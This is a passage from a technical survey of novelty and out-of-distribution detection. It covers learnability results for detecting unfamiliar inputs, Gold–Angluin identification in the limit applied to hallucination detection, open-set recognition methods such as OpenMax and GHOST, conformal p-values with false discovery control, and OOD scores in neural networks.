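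Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, the examples are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1, and the designer guarantees that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than 0.5 apart. Then no unfamiliar input can lie within 0.5 of an example. The three examples cover 0.5 to 1.5, 0.9 to 1.9 and 1.6 to 2.6, so the program accepts everything from 0.5 to 2.6. It flags 3.0, which is 0.9 from the nearest example. 3.0 may be familiar, but the guarantee also allows a familiar source that produces only the three examples and an unfamiliar source that produces only 3.0. If 2.6 later appears as an example, the program extends its range to 3.1 and accepts 3.0.

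The accepted range depends heavily on what the designer assumes:

| Assumption | Inputs accepted after 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | the three examples |
| A gap of more than 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.7 and 1.8 to 2.4 |
| A gap of more than 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Familiar inputs fill a single interval | 1.0 to 2.1 |

Familiar examples can't show whether an assumed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is real. If unfamiliar inputs start at 2.4, a program that uses an assumed gap of 0.5 will accept some of them, and the error will go undetected. A single labelled unfamiliar example could reveal the mistake. For instance, an unfamiliar input at 2.5 is only 0.4 from the familiar example at 2.1, which is less than the assumed gap.

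Garov and Chaudhuri examined several assumptions and found which kinds of learnability each allows:

| Assumption | One sample size for every pair | Program chooses when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | impossible | impossible |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum width | possible |
| Disjoint supports, and a known limit on how abruptly one of the densities changes | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum width | possible |
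| Disjoint supports and a convex familiar region | possible on a line, impossible in two or more dimensions | possible on a line, impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | possible on a line, impossible in two or more dimensions | possible |

A limit on how abruptly a density can change works much like a gap. If the unfamiliar density changes slowly and is zero at every familiar point, it must be low nearby, so the program can accept small regions around its examples. If the limit applies to the familiar density instead, that density must be low near unfamiliar inputs, so the program accepts only regions where examples are common. Many out-of-distribution scores for neural networks are also based on distance or density.

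A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On a line, a convex region is an interval, so the program can accept everything between its smallest and largest examples. After 99 examples, it rejects at most 2% of familiar inputs on average. In two dimensions, the program can likewise accept the smallest convex region around the examples. But suppose 99% of familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc and 1% lie inside. The accepted region is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it misses 99% of familiar inputs however many examples there are. If the familiar distribution has a density, the edge has probability zero and the method eventually works. It can still need arbitrarily many examples, because nearly all the inputs may fall in a very thin ring just inside the edge.

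### How many examples a gap requires

Garov and Chaudhuri's proof for supports with a gap also gives a sample size. Suppose the inputs have n dimensions, the familiar region is at most R wide, and the gap is more than τ. The proof divides the space around the first example into M small cubes, with M < (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ. The cubes are so small that one example in a cube is enough for the program to accept all of it. The program therefore needs enough examples to reach every cube that contains a noticeable share of familiar inputs, and

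N = (M/ε) × ln(M/δ)

is sufficient.

If the region is 2 units wide, the gap is 0.5, and ε and δ are both 5%, the formula gives about 800 examples on a line, 20,000 in two dimensions and 76 quadrillion in ten. The cube argument may greatly overestimate how many examples a program needs. But no method can avoid exponential growth, because the number of points that fit into the region more than τ apart also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if any split of 3N such points into familiar and unfamiliar ones is possible, a program with N examples can't guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2.

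These results are for the worst pair that the assumptions allow. Practical detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, which Garov and Chaudhuri suggest may be because the data have favourable properties and nobody chose them to defeat the detector.

### Why a small hypothesis set can still be unlearnable

The theory of learning from positive examples explains why a program may be unable to learn even a rule that excludes only a single number. In this theory, the closure of a set of examples is the set of inputs accepted by every hypothesis consistent with those examples. When unfamiliar inputs can appear anywhere outside the true set, accepting the closure is the same as following Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure.

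Ben-David and colleagues state the classical result that a hypothesis set is learnable from positive examples exactly when the set of all finite intersections of its hypotheses has a finite VC dimension. Intervals meet this condition because two overlapping intervals intersect in another interval. But if each hypothesis contains every number except one, finite intersections can exclude any finite set of numbers, so taking intersections raises the VC dimension from 1 to infinity. After any finite number of examples, any unseen number could still be the excluded one, so the closure contains only the examples.

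This classical result lets the program accept a set that is not one of its hypotheses. Ben-David and colleagues determined what happens if it must choose one of them. Suppose the familiar set is {1}, {2} or {1, 2, i}, where i is some whole number above 2. After many 1s and many 2s, the closure is {1, 2}, but this isn't a hypothesis, so the program has to add a third number, which may be unfamiliar. If it picks that number at random from 1,000 candidates, it accepts any particular unfamiliar number with a probability of at most 0.1%. Ben-David and colleagues proved that learning under this restriction is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the program can always randomise its choice to keep the probability of accepting any particular unfamiliar observation low.

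A program can also learn more by asking questions. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) studied Valiant's original model, in which the program sees only positive examples but may also ask whether any input it chooses belongs to the set. It must never accept an input outside the set. Without questions, the program can't learn sets with one straight boundary in two or more dimensions, because the intersections of such sets include polygons with any number of sides. If it can ask questions, it can learn these sets, and the number of examples and questions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

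Asking questions doesn't always help, though. Hanneke and colleagues show that on an infinite domain, a program still can't learn the class made up of "everything" and, for each possible x, "everything except x". It could ask about a million inputs and still miss the exception.

### Identifying a set in the limit

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard of success that needs no probabilities. He called the unknown set a language because he was interested in how people learn grammar from examples, but its members can be any items. An adversary picks a language from a list that the program knows. It presents the language's members one by one, in any order and with repetitions, as long as each member eventually appears. After every item, the program guesses the language. The program identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct, even if it doesn't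 know when it has reached that point.

Gold showed that even this is impossible for some simple lists. Suppose the list contains every finite set of positive whole numbers and the infinite set of all positive whole numbers. The adversary presents 1 repeatedly until the program guesses {1}, which must happen eventually because {1} may be the correct answer. It then presents 2 until the program guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. This sequence contains every positive whole number, so the infinite set is correct, but the program returns to a finite guess infinitely often.

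In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Every language L on the list must have a tell-tale, which is a finite subset T of L such that

no language on the list contains T and is also a proper subset of L.

Once the tell-tale has appeared, the program can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one contained in L. In Gold's example, each finite set is its own tell-tale, but the infinite set has none, because every finite subset of it is also on the list.

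If tell-tales exist, the program can always guess the first language on the list that contains all the items so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If a language listed before the true one lacks some member of the true language, that member will eventually appear and rule it out. If an earlier language contains all the true language's members and more, its tell-tale can never appear in full. Otherwise the true language would contain that tell-tale and be a proper subset of the earlier language, which is impossible by the definition of a tell-tale. The program therefore settles on the true language once the true language's tell-tale has appeared in full and the data have ruled out the earlier languages that lack one of its members.

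*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) states this equivalence for learners that need not be computable. Even when tell-tales exist, an actual program also needs a way to obtain them, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes.

The condition is hard to meet. The regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, fail it because they include every finite set of strings and also the set of all strings. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives another example, a collection containing the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. Any finite set of integers is contained in infinitely many of the sets that lack one, so it cannot be a tell-tale for the full set. A program allowed two guesses at a time would succeed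 on this collection. It could put the integers in a fixed order and always guess the full set and the set that lacks only the first integer not yet seen.

### Detecting outputs that leave the true language

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program that learns only from true statements could detect a large language model's hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They treat the true statements as an unknown language K from a known list, and the model's possible outputs as a set G. At each step, the program receives another member of K and can check whether particular statements belong to G. It then outputs whether G lies entirely within K. The program succeeds if its outputs are correct from some point on, for every K on the list, every G and every order in which the members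 of K are presented.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the languages on the list are identifiable in the limit. The proof converts each kind of program into the other:

- **From identification to detection:** The program takes the current guess for K and goes through the first t possible statements at step t. If one of them belongs to G but not to the guessed language, it reports a hallucination. Once the guess is correct, any false statement in G will turn up after finitely many steps.
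- **From detection to identification:** The program treats each candidate language as if it were the output of a model and runs the detector on it. It guesses the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and that the detector considers free of hallucinations. The examples eventually rule out earlier candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those with false ones.

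Gold's example shows the difficulty. Suppose G contains every positive whole number. G then contains hallucinations if K is finite, but none if K is the set of all positive whole numbers. The adversary presents 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then 2 until it does so again, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and G contains no hallucinations, but the detector never stops reporting them.

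Labelled negative examples remove the difficulty. In Karbasi and colleagues' second version of the game, the adversary presents every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The program reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement that is labelled false and belongs to G. If G contains a false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label, and if G contains none, the program never reports a hallucination. This works for every countable list of languages.

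Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited because the method only looks up each statement and doesn't learn anything from the labels. It never uses the list of possible languages, and it may have to wait for the label of the one false statement in G. A useful detector would have to generalise from a modest number of labels, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many it would need. Other information can also help. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues (2026) made many more languages identifiable by also showing the program the steps of a machine that recognises the language.

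The positive results assume that every true statement eventually appears, which no real training set can ensure. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) studied an adversary that may leave out some members, as long as it still presents infinitely many. Suppose each language contains all whole numbers except one. If the missing number is odd and the adversary presents only even numbers, the program can't work out which number is missing, but it can still generate new members by choosing even numbers it hasn't seen. Kleinberg and Wei proved that generating new members is possible in this setting for every countable list of languages, so a program may be able to produce valid items forever even if it can't recognise all invalid ones.

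### A list that is identifiable after all

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, where Lᵢ contains all positive multiples of i. This list satisfies Angluin's condition, so their theorem implies that a hallucination detector exists for it, but they state that none exists.

The tell-tale of Lᵢ is the single number i. If another language Lⱼ contains i, then i is a multiple of j, so every multiple of i is also a multiple of j. Lⱼ therefore contains all of Lᵢ and can't be a proper subset of it.

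A program can identify the language by computing the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. Suppose the true language is L₂ and the first numbers are 12, 18 and 8. The greatest common divisor is 12 after the first number, 6 after the second and 2 after the third, and it can't fall further because every member of L₂ is even. In general, if the true language is Lᵢ, the guess is correct by the time i appears. The detector then works as in the proof. It accepts a model that outputs multiples of 4, and it rejects one that outputs multiples of 3 as soon as it checks 3.

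The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, and may come from a correct observation in the same paper that L₁ contains every number and so remains consistent with any data. A program therefore can't identify the language by waiting until only one candidate is left, but it can choose the smallest consistent candidate, which always exists for this list.

### Judging one item at a time

Detecting hallucinations is hard because G can contain infinitely many items. To judge a single item, a program only needs to memorise the examples. It labels the item unfamiliar until it appears among them, and familiar from then on. Items in the language eventually appear and items outside it never do, so the label changes at most once and ends up correct. This method works for any language, including all those in Gold's example. As with enumerable sets, the program can never rule out that an unseen item will appear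 later.

A program that flags each item on its first appearance and then memorises it will raise many false alarms early on. If a source produces 1,000 equally common items at random, the program will eventually raise 1,000 false alarms, one for each item. After 1,000 draws, about 37% of the items will still be missing from its memory, and the last one takes an average of about 7,500 draws to appear. If the items are precise measurements that never repeat, every one will set off a false alarm.

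A suitable hypothesis set greatly reduces false alarms. Given the examples 12, 18 and 8, a program designed for languages that consist of the multiples of some number accepts every even number, whereas one that only memorises its examples still flags 10.

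## Open-set recognition: rejecting unknown classes

Familiar examples often come with labels that sort them into classes, such as bird species or types of aircraft. An ordinary classifier learns to tell these classes apart, but it cannot report that an image belongs to none of them. A neural network, for example, computes a score vⱼ for each known class j, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

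P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σ exp(vᵢ), summed over the known classes i.

The division makes the probabilities add up to one, as in a Bayesian posterior, and it has the same drawback. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. An image that fits every class badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that fits the first class well.

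In open-set recognition, a program should reject test items from classes that were absent from training. The simplest method is to reject an image when the network gives no class a high probability. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this helps only somewhat, because few unknown images leave the network uncertain. Other researchers had constructed "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks classify with near certainty. A designer could instead train an extra "other" class on irrelevant objects, but no training set can include every kind of unknown object. The catch-all hypothesis with a chosen likelihood has the same weakness.

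### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) traced the problem to the shape of the region a classifier accepts. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side, however far it is from any training example. If the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, a raccoon that falls on the dogs' side is classified as a dog.

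Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known data open space. Their open-space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies there:

R_O(f) = volume of open space that f accepts / total volume that f accepts.

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball around the data, since they could otherwise be infinite. Suppose a program learns to recognise higher-rate parcels from examples spread between 5 and 10 kg, and open space begins 1 kg from the nearest example. With a single cut-off at 4 kg, the program accepts all heavier parcels. If the scale stops at 100 kg, open space makes up 89 kg of the accepted 96 kg range, so the risk is 93%. If the program also rejects parcels above 12 kg, the risk falls to 12.5%.

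The program then looks for the rule f in its hypothesis set that minimises

R_O(f) + λ × R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ determines how much that error counts. The hypothesis set matters a great deal here. A rule that accepts only a tiny region around each training example makes both terms zero, but it rejects almost every new member of the class. Scheirer and colleagues used simple rules that add a second, parallel boundary to the first, so that the program accepts only the slab between them. In two or more dimensions, however, a slab still extends infinitely far in some directions.

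In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), Scheirer, Jain and Boult added the stricter requirement that the probability of belonging to a class should fall as an input moves away from the known data into open space. They call a model that meets this requirement a compact abating probability. For instance, if the probability is e⁻ᵈ at a distance d from the nearest known example, a threshold of 10% rejects every input more than 2.3 units away. With softmax applied to linear scores, the probability of a class can instead approach 100% as the input moves further from the boundary.

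### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult applied this idea to neural networks with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax. It works as follows:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of these images from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiments). The curve converts any distance into an estimated probability w that the image is an outlier.
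3. For a new image, take the α classes with the highest scores. Move a fraction w × (α − i)/α of the i-th highest score to an extra class called "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to the revised scores, including the score for "unknown".
5. Reject the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a network gives a strange fish scores of 6 for shark, 4 for whale and 1 for baseball. Softmax gives shark a probability of 88%. But the fish's scores are far from the averages for both sharks and whales, with w = 0.9 for each. If α is 3, OpenMax moves 60% of the shark score and 30% of the whale score to "unknown". The scores are then 2.4 for shark, 2.8 for whale, 1 for baseball and 4.8 for "unknown", which gives "unknown" a probability of 80%. For a typical shark with the same three original scores, w might be 0.05 for shark and 0.9 for whale,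 and OpenMax would give shark a probability of 93%.

Bendale and Boult's printed algorithm uses 1 − w instead of w, which contradicts their explanation. That version would accept the strange fish as a shark and reject the typical shark.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on 1,000 classes of images. The test set had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or about 4% of the total. It was good at rejecting fooling images but often failed to reject unknown classes that closely resembled a known one, such as another type of shark. They also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only in the space of the network's scores. An unknown object can look quite different from a known class and still produce similar scores.

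### Current methods

OpenMax is still a common baseline, according to *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026), but it is no longer the strongest method. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) cite a large-scale evaluation in which some simple baselines outperformed it. OpenMax's Weibull curve depends on a few extreme training images, so a single mislabelled one can distort it.

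GHOST uses all the correctly classified images of each class to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every feature that the network computes just before the class scores. For a new image, it adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from its mean for the predicted class, then divides that class's score by the sum. If two images have a score of 12 but their deviations add up to 4 and 24, their final values are 3 and 0.5, so a threshold of 1 rejects only the second. GHOST significantly outperformed earlier methods in tests with several networks and four sets of unknown images.

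Classifiers that are more accurate on known classes tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones, according to *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026). But Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found an exception with aircraft. Switching to a stronger network raised the share of known aircraft that the program accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. However, the program also accepted more of the unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, up from 48% to 87%.

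Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, a method that checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class. The image should be close to training examples of that class, closer to them than to those of any other class, surrounded mainly by examples with that label, and nearer to that class's average than to any other class's. The weakest of these four results determines the local risk, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. EGUR-A then combines the local risk with a measure of how poorly the image fits the known data as a whole.

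The table shows the share of confidently labelled unknown images that each method accepted. The thresholds were set so that all three methods rejected the same share of known images. ViM, which also measures how well an image fits the known data as a whole, was the best of the earlier methods in this comparison.

| Images | Known images rejected | Softmax confidence | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
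| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet, 500 known classes | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

EGUR-A had the lowest rate each time, but on the aircraft it accepted and correctly named only 27% of the known images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, EGUR-A accepted 49% of all unknown birds and ViM accepted 62%. The unknown classes in these benchmarks were chosen to resemble the known ones, which makes them hard to reject. In two tests with images of textures, which look nothing like birds or aircraft, EGUR-A accepted none.

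The comparison may also be slightly biased towards EGUR-A, because Chen and colleagues justify one step of the rule for combining the two risks by its effect on the unknown aircraft. However, the rule also gave the best of the available weights for a separate set of car images.

### A thresholded score as an indicator function

However elaborate the score s(x), the final decision has the same form:

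accept(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

EGUR-A, which Chen and colleagues present as an alternative to comparing a single score with a threshold, also ends by comparing one combined risk with a threshold. Its output is an indicator function, as in the exact membership test, but the set consists of classes instead of individual items. If hammerhead sharks are a known class, a photograph of one from an unusual angle should therefore count as known even if no training image looks like it.

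The boundary is also only an estimate, so the program may reject the unusual hammerhead and accept an unknown species whose features overlap with those of a known one. The results on learnability imply that examples of known species alone can't show how often the second error will occur.

A program that rejects an observation as unknown can still report which known classes it resembles. *Hi-OSCAR* (McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues, 2025) arranges activities recorded by wearable sensors in a tree, with similar activities on neighbouring branches. The program follows the most probable path from the root and stops where the choice between branches becomes too uncertain. In the paper's example, it rejects kicking as unknown but places it near cycling and running. This resembles partial identification in the exact test.

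### Setting the threshold with held-out data

Conformal p-values are a way to set the threshold so that it gives a known false-alarm rate. The program trains its score on some of the familiar data and holds back n other familiar items for calibration. If higher scores mean more unusual items, the p-value of a new item is

p = (1 + number of held-out items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 19 held-out images. If two of them score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. If none do, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A program that rejects images with a p-value of at most 0.05 therefore rejects only those that score higher than all 19 held-out images.

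If the new image is familiar and exchangeable with the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of coming first, whatever the distribution of the scores (ties only make the test more cautious). This guarantee does not require a good classifier and holds for any number of held-out images. However, random scores would also satisfy it, while detecting only 5% of unknown images. The guarantee may not hold if the images are not exchangeable, for example because the held-out photographs were taken by day and the new ones at night.

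The 5% rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 19 images, the highest score has a 14% chance of being so low that the real false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. With 999 images, the real rate is usually between 3.6% and 6.4%.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies new classes that come from the same source as the known ones. The source has so many classes that some have not appeared yet. Conformal methods usually output a set of possible labels that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set can contain only labels seen so far, it misses every new class. In the moth example, where the chance of a new species was about 5%, the guarantee could fall from 90% to 85%.

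To restore the guarantee, Xie and colleagues let the set include a "joker", which stands for every unseen label. They decide when to include it by testing the hypothesis that the item's class is new, using p-values they link to the Good–Turing estimate. A small p-value means the class has probably appeared before, so the program can leave the joker out.

### False discoveries among many tests

A 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when a program checks many items. Among 1,000 images of which 10 are novel, it produces about 50 false alarms. Even if the program finds all 10 novel images, more than 80% of its alarms are false. The false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among flagged items, may be a more useful target.

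The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k items. For example, suppose ten images have p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and five higher values. With α at 10%, the limits rise in steps of 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.10. The fourth p-value, 0.03, is within its limit of 0.04, and all later ones exceed theirs, so the program flags the first four images.

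The p-values depend on each other because they share the same held-out data. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) credits earlier work with showing that this kind of dependence does not invalidate the procedure. But the program needs enough held-out items, because with n of them no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 test items and α at 10%, it needs about 10,000 held-out items if only one test item is likely to be flagged, but about 100 if 100 are sure to be flagged.

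Their method, AdaDetect, also learns from the unlabelled test items. It splits the familiar data in two and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a mixture of the second part and the test items. Since novelties occur only in the mixture, a good classifier gives them high scores. In one example, the familiar items are handwritten 4s and the test items include some 9s, so the classifier can learn which features separate the two digits without any labelled 9s. The training treats the second part and the test items alike, which keeps the familiar test items exchangeable with the second part. The program can therefore use the second part to compute valid p-values.

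### Novelty in context

An item can be ordinary overall but unusual in its circumstances, like the deer in a crowded city street. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a conformal method for such cases. One of its examples is a bicycle rental service with peaks around 8:00 and 18:00.

Suppose the service rents out 200 bicycles between 3:00 and 4:00 a.m. If 40 of 99 held-out hours had at least 200 rentals, the ordinary p-value is 41/100, or 0.41, which raises no suspicion. The new method estimates how extreme the number is for that time of night, giving more weight to hours near that time. It does the same for every held-out hour, using that hour's own time of day, and ranks these estimates instead of the raw numbers. If only one held-out hour was at least as extreme for its time of day, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02.

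Focusing on similar hours leaves less data for each estimate, so Wu and colleagues also include the other test items, with weights to correct for any novelties among them. The p-values remain valid for any sample size, but they no longer have the kind of dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires, so the method uses a more elaborate procedure to control the false discovery rate. The proof assumes that the circumstances have the same distribution in the held-out and test data, so it does not cover a service that calibrates on whole days and then tests only nights. In their experiments, the method still kept the rate below its target under some shifts of this kind.

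### Classes that arrive over time

Rejecting an unknown class is only the first step if more examples of it will follow. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) introduces the benchmark KOWL-718 to test what happens next. It combines three successive versions of a collection of human activity videos. A predictor starts with 409 activities, and each of ten rounds adds 14 to 46 more, for a total of 718. In each round, the predictor first classifies the new videos without labels, then receives labels for all, half or none of that round's training videos and can update itself.

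The benchmark separates detection (deciding whether a video shows an unknown activity) from recognition (grouping the unknown videos into new classes). For detection, Prijatelj and colleagues tried thresholds on softmax probabilities and a method that describes each class by clusters of features. The thresholds worked better, but they still performed poorly.

Accuracy was a misleading measure because it depends on the share of new activities, which changes between rounds. A detector that classifies every test video as "known" is right for 57% of them in the second round and 97% in the sixth. The clustering method did almost exactly this when it received all the labels. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore also report a correlation measure, which is close to zero for such a detector.

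Recognition was harder still, with most results below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means that the groups are unrelated to the real activities and 1 means a perfect match. The best predictor, a version of the clustering method that received no labels after the start, never exceeded 0.4. Classification also got worse over the rounds, even for predictors that received every label. Prijatelj and colleagues attribute this to the features, which came from networks trained only on the original activities and did not change afterwards.

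They also tested the networks on altered videos of known activities. Rotating the picture or inverting its colours clearly reduced accuracy, although the activity and its correct label stayed the same. A predictor that mistakes such changes for new activities could keep raising false alarms after someone knocks over the camera.

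## Out-of-distribution scores in neural networks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input came from a different source than the training data. The difference may be a change in appearance, called a covariate shift, as when a knocked-over camera films the same activities, or the arrival of new classes, called a semantic shift. Most detectors take a network that already classifies familiar inputs, compute a score from its internal values and compare that score with a threshold. Conformal p-values can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, and the share of unfamiliar inputs caught at that rate then depends on the score.

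### Three scores from one network

An image classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then computes the class scores vⱼ, or logits, that softmax turns into probabilities. The simplest OOD score is the highest softmax probability, and a low value counts as unfamiliar. The energy score uses only the denominator of the softmax formula:

log Σ exp(vⱼ), summed over the known classes.

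It is large whenever at least one logit is large, and a small value counts as unfamiliar. (Strictly speaking, the energy is minus this quantity.)

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a dog has logits of 10, 9.9 and 0. The highest probability is only 0.52 because the first two classes nearly tie, so the image looks unfamiliar by that measure. Its energy score is 10.6, which looks familiar if most training images score around 10. In other cases, the energy score can be low even though the highest probability is not. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same highest probability as logits of −8, −9 and −10, but the energy scores are 2.4 and −7.6.

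The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, but training does little to make that level reliable. The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit for an image would not change the loss.

Other scores measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. The squared Mahalanobis distance between a feature vector z and a class with average μ is

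(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ),

where S is the covariance matrix of the familiar features, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance. A deviation of 5 therefore adds 25 to the total for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10. Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of a class and simply measure the distance to the k-th closest training image.

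### How researchers grade a score

The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random familiar input is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5. For example, if three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83.

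The AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but a user must choose one to decide which inputs to accept. Many papers therefore also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If the scores were random, this share would also be 95%.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared twelve scores on standard image benchmarks in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their own, the Vendi novelty score, measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each class's training features, with more weight on classes to which the network assigns higher probability. The table gives the AUROC of four scores. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The last two columns give results for a "far" test set, which looks quite different from ImageNet, and a "near" one, which resembles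 it.

| Score | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet, average | iNaturalist (far) | SSB-Hard (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Refined Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Vendi novelty score | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best score, the Vendi novelty score, still accepts 13% of the unfamiliar images in iNaturalist and 76% of those in SSB-Hard, which are more like the familiar ones.

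A single score also does little to show why an input is unfamiliar. In tests with networks trained on CIFAR-10, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but that scores for different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

### Uncertainty and distance answer other questions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores measure the wrong things. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure the network is about which known class to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures whether the input came from another source, and training a classifier only on familiar classes does not teach it to tell the difference. A network that separates cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog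 as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but it produced almost the same features for dogs as for cats because its training had not required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

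Larger networks trained on ImageNet have the same problem to a lesser degree. To estimate the best result possible with a given set of features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Even with this information, which no real detector has, the "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar images from other classes. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

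Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may have no way to select the useful ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions of greatest variation, and picked the number that worked best for each unfamiliar test set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the choice that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images, so a designer can't make this choice without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will turn up.

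Scores based on logits go wrong in two ways. First, networks are often unsure how to label familiar images that show objects from several classes, as many ImageNet photographs do. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. Second, networks can be confident about unfamiliar images. Pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar test sets, thresholds on the highest softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

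A low AUROC can also come from a faulty benchmark. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them to learn what was familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs for this error flagged only one, which is known to be hard for other reasons. The corrected tests supported the critique. In 19 of them, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

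### Why the usual remedies fall short

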